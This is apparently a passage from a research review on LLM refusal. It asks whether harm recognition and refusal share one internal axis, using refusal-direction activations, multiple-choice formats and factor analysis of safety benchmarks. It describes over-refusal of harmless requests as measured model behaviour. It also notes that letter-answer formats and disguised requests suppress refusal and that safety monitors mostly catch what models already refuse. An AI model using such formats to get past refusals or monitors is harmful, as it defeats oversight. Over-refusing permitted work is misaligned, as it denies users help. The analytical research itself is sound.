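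The refusal direction may also partly reflect harm, because the BeaverTails prompts that a model refuses are probably more harmful than those it answers. In the two-number model used earlier, where the first number is harm and the second is refusal, suppose that refused prompts average (0.9, 1) and answered prompts average (0.3, 0). The direction is the difference between these averages, (0.6, 1). An open hazardous question at (1, 1) has a dot product of 1.6 with this direction. If the letter instruction removed only the refusal, the question would move to (1, 0) and its dot product would fall to 0.6, or 38% of the original.

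Llama kept about 8%. If the format itself doesn't shift the readings, the harm reading must have fallen too, unless the direction gives harm less than a tenth of the weight it gives refusal. A direction with no harm component wouldn't measure recognition at all, so in either case the drop is not evidence that recognition stayed intact.

Chen and colleagues' results offer weak behavioural evidence that models retain some recognition of harm when requests are posed as multiple-choice questions. Models that choose a refusal option when one is available probably still recognise that something is wrong with the request, though the option itself could prompt them to look for harm they would otherwise have missed. Many models refused again when the multiple-choice prompts also asked for a concrete procedure, but that addition may make the request look more harmful.

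As with jailbreaks, refusal rates alone can't show whether a model's harm representation is intact. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, adds that the remedy depends on the answer. If the representation is intact, its link to refusal needs repair; otherwise, the model needs more or better safety training data. The researchers tried to distinguish the two cases with a probe but withdrew the attempt.

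A direct measurement could work like this:

1. Take hazardous questions and harmless exam questions on the same subjects. Ask each one openly, with options, and with options plus the letter instruction.
2. End every prompt with the same words. Epifantsev and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts ended with "Answer:", and the token that ends an instruction strongly affects harm readings there.
3. Build a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts that the model answered, using all three formats. Build a refusal direction from harmful prompts that it refused or answered, using the two formats without the letter instruction.
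4. Read harm at the end of the question and refusal at the end of the prompt. Compare each hazardous question with harmless questions in the same format.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) provides a partial template by measuring harm and refusal at those two positions, both relative to 10,000 harmless prompts. The refusal reading tracked the harm reading, but both directions came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so they may share much of the same information.

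The possible results would mean different things:

| Harm reading with the letter instruction | Refusal reading | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Falls | The format affects refusal without affecting recognition |
| Falls | Falls | The format weakens recognition, or the two share one axis |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The format changes only what the model writes |

The instruction to answer with a letter must come before the question, as in Epifantsev and colleagues' prompts. If it came afterwards, it could not affect a harm reading taken at the end of the question, so the unchanged reading in the first row would be guaranteed. Researchers should also ask the model directly whether each question could cause harm, using neutral answer words because "Certainly" and "No" are ambiguous.

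### How far the comparison with mood ratings holds

In both fields, the allowed answers change the relationship that researchers measure. Yik found this when students rated the same moment in three formats. A forced choice can even fix the correlation in advance. *Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli* had people judge faces, scenes and words as either positive or negative, and also collected separate ratings of how positive and how negative they seemed. In the forced choice, each person's share of positive judgments falls as the share of negative ones rises, so the two shares would correlate at −1 whatever people felt. The separate ratings of ambiguous items correlated at only −0.12.

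The instruction to answer with a letter instead holds refusal near zero for every question. A score that never varies can't correlate with anything, so harm and refusal would look unrelated even in a model with a single axis. Truncated rating scales can similarly hide an opposition between feelings.

The comparison with Yik's students is limited because the format takes effect at a different time in each case. Most of the students had the feeling a day before they saw the questionnaire, so its format could change how they remembered or reported the feeling, but not the feeling itself. A language model processes the instruction to answer with a letter before the question, so the instruction can change how the model represents the question from the start. Llama's low refusal reading at layer 11 suggests that this happens, although this evidence lacks a control.

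Multiple-choice questions also require steps that open questions don't. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied Qwen3 8B and a small Llama model. Probes could identify which option the model would choose as soon as it had processed the last option, but could identify the matching letter only closer to the answer. When the researchers shuffled the letters without moving the options, the early probes still identified the chosen option's position but no longer its letter. The models apparently select an option first and match it to its letter later.

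This limits how far researchers can use the psychologists' remedy for format effects, which is to combine several formats, as Green and colleagues did. The remedy assumes that the underlying feeling is the same in every format. If the answer format changes a model's harm or refusal reading, combining formats would average different internal states instead of giving a better estimate of one.

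## Factor analysis of refusals across many models

Most of the experiments so far examine one model at a time. Another approach, taken from psychometrics (the study of how to build and check psychological tests), is to give many models the same test and see which items they pass and fail together. Two studies did this with harmful requests and reached opposite conclusions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found a single factor and inferred that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found that one factor was not enough.

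### From a table of replies to a factor

Both studies start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test item. A cell contains 1 if the model's reply was safe and 0 otherwise. Two items correlate if the same models tend to pass both, and factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain these correlations.

The eigenvalues of the correlations give a first idea of how many factors there are. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one dimension, and together they add up to the number of items. With four items, for example:

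| Correlations | Eigenvalues | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 between all items | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 7 |
| 0.6 within two pairs, 0.4 between the pairs | 2.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.6 within two pairs, 0 between the pairs | 1.6, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 |

Item response theory (IRT) instead predicts each cell of the table. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model i passes item j is:

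P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θ is the model's position on the hidden factor, usually called its ability, and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A model whose ability is 1 above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3. A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination. A more flexible one adds a floor, c, so that even the least able models sometimes pass:

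P = cⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

With several factors, each model has several abilities, and the formula adds up their contributions. The word "ability" can mislead, because when every item is a harmful request, a model that refuses everything gets the highest score whether or not it can recognise harm.

### One factor in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. They collected ten replies to each prompt in each language from each of 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, about 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 scored the replies from 1 (fully harmful) to 5 (a clear refusal), and a 4 or 5 counted as safe.

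The study used ten replies per prompt because random variation can hide a factor, just as measurement error weakens the measured correlations between moods. In simulated data with only one factor, the largest dimension accounted for 24% of the variation with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten.

They cite a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure of sampling adequacy of 0.942 out of 1 and a first eigenvalue 7.37 times the second to support their conclusion that safety is mainly one-dimensional. Only the eigenvalue ratio is evidence about the number of factors. Sampling adequacy compares the correlations between items with the correlations that remain after controlling for all the other items. A high value means that the items have enough in common for factor analysis to be worthwhile, but it can occur whether they share one factor or two.

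The ratio is also compatible with two factors. Suppose that the items form two equal groups, each measuring its own factor, and that the factors correlate at φ. With many items, the ratio is then:

first eigenvalue ÷ second eigenvalue ≈ (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

A correlation of 0.76 gives a ratio of about 7.37. Zhang and colleagues accepted a single factor if the ratio was above 3, a threshold that two factors with a correlation just over 0.5 would pass. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

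They also checked whether items about the same kind of harm still correlated after accounting for the single factor. The average remaining correlation was 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them. This is good evidence against a separate factor for each kind of harm. But correlations from a factor that cuts across the categories, such as how a prompt disguises its purpose, could still cancel out in these averages.

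### More than one factor in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. They used 398 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Of these, 199 are direct requests, 99 are contextual (they place the request in a longer scenario) and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two AI judges scored each reply, and a model passed an item only if both judges gave it the top score.

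To compare IRT models, they fitted each one to 80% of the table's cells and predicted the rest, using five random splits. They measured the error as log-loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the IRT model gave to the actual result. Always predicting the overall pass rate of 67% would give an error of about 0.63.

| IRT model | Factors | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Same discrimination for every item | 1 | 0.330 |
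| Discrimination varies (the basic model) | 1 | 0.470 |
| Discrimination varies, with a floor | 1 | 0.322 |
| Same discrimination for every item | 3 | 0.263 |
| Discrimination varies | 3 | 0.258 |

The three factors correspond to the three types of item. They reduce the error from 0.470 in the basic one-factor model to 0.258. Adding a floor to the one-factor model reduces the error to 0.322, about 70% of that improvement, so most of the apparent need for more factors disappears once the response curve is better specified.

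The basic model's error of 0.470 is suspicious because the simpler model with equal discriminations does much better. The basic model includes the simpler one as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well if the fitting succeeds. Stewart and colleagues report the AIC, which adds a penalty for the number of parameters to a measure of misfit on the training data. Subtracting the penalty leaves a misfit of about 24,100 for the basic model and 16,200 for the simpler one. The fitting procedure evidently failed to find good parameter values for the basic model, so the 0.470 error is weak evidence about the number of factors.

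Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also fitted these models to HarmBench, with a different and larger group of language models. Letting discrimination vary improved the AIC. Adding a floor improved it further, but not on any of their seven other benchmarks. They suggest that lenient judging of some items creates the floor.

Three factors still do better in the fair comparison, which is with the one-factor model that has a floor (log loss of 0.258 against 0.322). Stewart and colleagues fitted each model 20 times per split from different starting values, and every three-factor fit predicted better than every one-factor fit with a floor. The gain is modest, as the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual result rises from 72% to 77%.

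The factors for direct and contextual requests correlate strongly, at 0.785. The copyright factor correlates at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues explain that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that doesn't know a song's lyrics can pass without refusing, so the copyright factor, the most distinct of the three, probably has little to do with harm recognition or refusal.

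Without the copyright items, separate factors for direct and contextual requests gave an error of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for one factor. Two factors did better in all five splits, but the typical probability rose by only about one percentage point. Stewart and colleagues made this comparison only with the basic response curve, and adding a floor to the curve might remove some or all of the difference, as it removed most of the difference on the full set.

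Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If one factor explains all the items, models with the same ability should do equally well on each item, whoever made them. When they matched the models on overall ability, the two developers' models still differed on 13 items. When they matched them separately on each type of item, only one difference remained. Most of the 13 differences may therefore have come from combining different types of item in one score. But they caution that the separate ability estimates use the same items being tested, so the matching could hide real differences between the developers' models.

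### Why both results can be right

The studies may disagree very little, because correlated factors can also produce a high ratio of eigenvalues. By the formula for this ratio, two equally large groups of items whose factors correlate at 0.785 would give 8.3, higher than the 7.37 in MultiJail. If every item measures its factor equally well, Stewart and colleagues' three correlations and the number of items of each type give a ratio of about 4.4. HarmBench's three-factor structure would therefore pass the test that Zhang and colleagues used to establish a single factor.

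Zhang and colleagues tested whether one factor dominates, while Stewart and colleagues tested whether adding factors improves predictions. One factor can dominate even if adding more improves predictions on the same data, so a single score may be good enough for ranking models overall but not for comparing them on a particular type of request.

### One factor from models with two dimensions

Zhang and colleagues also argue that, internally, models refuse different harms "primarily through a shared mechanism", and cite Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction as independent support. But their factor describes how models differ from one another, and that pattern need not match the structure within any one model.

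Suppose that every model has two separate dimensions. One is a harm reading, H, which is the same in all models. The other is a refusal reading, which also depends on how the request is worded and on how strict the model is:

refusal reading = H + w + s

Here w is the effect of the wording and s is the model's strictness, and the model refuses if the refusal reading is above 0. These are the results for three models:

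| Request | H | w | Lenient (s = −1.5) | Medium (s = 0) | Strict (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 2 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, alarming words | −2 | 3 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, disguised | 2 | −3 | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless, plain | −2 | 0 | Answers | Answers | Answers |

The medium model refuses a request it represents as harmless and answers one it represents as harmful, so it can't have a single axis for harm recognition and compliance. Yet one factor, strictness, explains every difference between the models. Harm recognition doesn't vary across the models, so it can't appear as a factor. For the same reason, factor analysis could miss the directions that researchers have found for different kinds of refusal within one model.

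Factor analysis can also produce the opposite error, finding two factors when each model has a single axis for harm and refusal. This could happen if developers differ in how they train models on cybercrime and on violence. Cybercrime requests would then fall higher on the axis than violent ones in some models, and lower in others. Each model would still refuse whenever a request's position on its single axis passed the cut-off.

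Some evidence suggests that real models differ largely in strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 134 models on eight benchmarks, including OR-Bench-Hard, on which models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on this benchmark correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Models that refused harmful requests more often therefore tended to refuse harmless ones more often too. They call the factor that captures this tendency "refusal strictness", though they warn that such names only summarise patterns in the scores. They also found factors for truthfulness and for what they call contextual harm.

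The pattern depends on which models and tests researchers choose. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found a correlation of only −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. If those models differed only in strictness, the correlation should be clearly negative. Some models did better than others on both measures. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied harmfully with 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% and complied harmfully with 11.7%. However, several models almost never complied harmfully, and scores clustered near zero weaken a correlation.

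### A second factor created by item difficulty

Item difficulty can produce a false second factor even when models differ in only one way. Suppose ten models differ only in strictness and take a test with four items. All but the most lenient pass the two easy items, and only the strictest passes the two hard ones.

The two easy items correlate at 1 because the same nine models pass both, and so do the two hard items. But for an easy item and a hard one, 10% of models pass both, 90% pass the easy item and 10% pass the hard item:

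correlation = (0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 0.11

The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.22, 1.78, 0 and 0, so an ordinary factor analysis would find two nearly independent factors. These might look like two kinds of harm if the hard items happened to be about the same topic. The cause is similar to the truncation of mood ratings. A pass-or-fail score discards how far each model is above or below the item's difficulty.

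IRT avoids this problem by estimating each item's difficulty, as long as the response curve has roughly the right shape. The floor in the one-factor model matters because an extra factor can improve predictions just by making up for a poorly shaped curve.

Stewart and colleagues also used a check without this protection. They compared HarmBench's eigenvalues with those of random data that had the same pass rates. Several were above the random level, and they took this as evidence against a single factor. But the items in the random data are unrelated, so the comparison can't show what a single factor would produce with items of different difficulty. In the example, the second eigenvalue is 1.78, well above the value of about 1 that unrelated items would give in a large sample.

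### Saturated tests, related models and AI judges

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. Its results then contain little information about how models differ, and a few unusual models can determine its factors. Stewart and colleagues left out three other HELM Safety datasets because they were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%.

MultiJail is close to this point. Claude configurations gave unsafe replies 2.3% to 4.4% of the time, DeepSeek about 3%, GPT 4.2% to 6.6% and Gemini 3.5% to 11.8%. Only Grok went higher, up to 28.1%. Grok's eight configurations without reasoning gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of the English prompts. The single factor may therefore largely reflect the difference between these configurations and the rest. Repeating the analysis without Grok would test this.

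Some of MultiJail's prompts are also harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English versions as benign or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. Refusing such a question counts as safe behavior, although it is evidence of strictness and not of harm recognition.

The 61 configurations also come from only 16 models, each run at up to four settings for how randomly it chooses words. Average ability differed by only 0.044 between settings of the same model. Copying each model's row several times would leave the correlations unchanged, so these near-copies probably didn't create the single factor, but they do make the sample look much larger than it is. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed 29 models on a difficult academic test and concluded that this was too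 few to rule out weaker separate factors.

HarmBench's 81 models are more varied, but many share a developer and probably much of their training. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance were more stable within a model family than between families, but standard factor analysis assumes that the test-takers are independent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis at all.

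An AI judge can create a factor too. If it is unusually strict about one type of item, the models whose writing style it marks down will fail those items together. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with human raters on more than 93% of replies, but small disagreements matter when unsafe replies are rare. GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method, and their pass mark is so strict that a nearly perfect reply counts as a failure.

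### Measuring recognition and refusal separately

Neither study can show whether harm recognition and refusal form one axis, because both measured only the safety of replies.

Adding harmless requests would help. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate how selectively a model refuses from how readily it refuses. Let H be the share of harmful requests it refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve:

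d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 0. If it becomes stricter and refuses 98% of harmful requests and 29% of harmless ones, d′ is still about 2.6, but c falls to −0.75.

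In 13 models, system prompts mainly changed c. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. But Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that d′ doesn't directly measure harm recognition. A model could recognise every harmful request and still have a low d′ because it answers many of them.

Asking models a separate question about harm would fill this gap. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models rate the harm in each of 300 requests from 1 to 5 and predict whether they would refuse it. The models then received each request again in a new conversation. They refused 57% of the requests Gondil classed as "likely harmful", and often answered requests they had predicted they would refuse. Gondil suggests that the models recognise these requests as harmful but have a higher threshold for refusing than they predict.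 However, the models gave the harm rating and the prediction together, so one could have influenced the other. A single axis would also produce a refusal rate like 57% for requests close to its cut-off.

A better test could combine the two methods:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests with matching topics, including disguised harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming words. Make them difficult enough that models differ, and use one version of each model.
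2. In one conversation, ask whether the request could cause harm, using neutral answer words. In another, make the request itself. Repeat both many times.
3. Calculate d′ and c for each model twice, once from its harm judgments and once from its refusals.
4. Within each model, look for pairs of requests where the model judges A to be harmful more often than B but refuses B more often than A.

Comparing the two values of d′ across models would show whether models that recognise harm better also refuse more selectively. The pairs in the last step are more informative about each model's structure. Consistent reversals in these pairs would be evidence against a single axis, as in state-trace analysis, wherever the model's cut-offs were. With so many pairs, some reversals will occur by chance, so researchers should identify them in half of the repetitions and check them in the other half.

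The model's stated judgment may still differ from its internal harm reading, partly because asking about harm directly could make it examine the request more closely. With open models, researchers could also read the activations at the end of each request in conversations without the harm question, and check whether the same reversals appear there.
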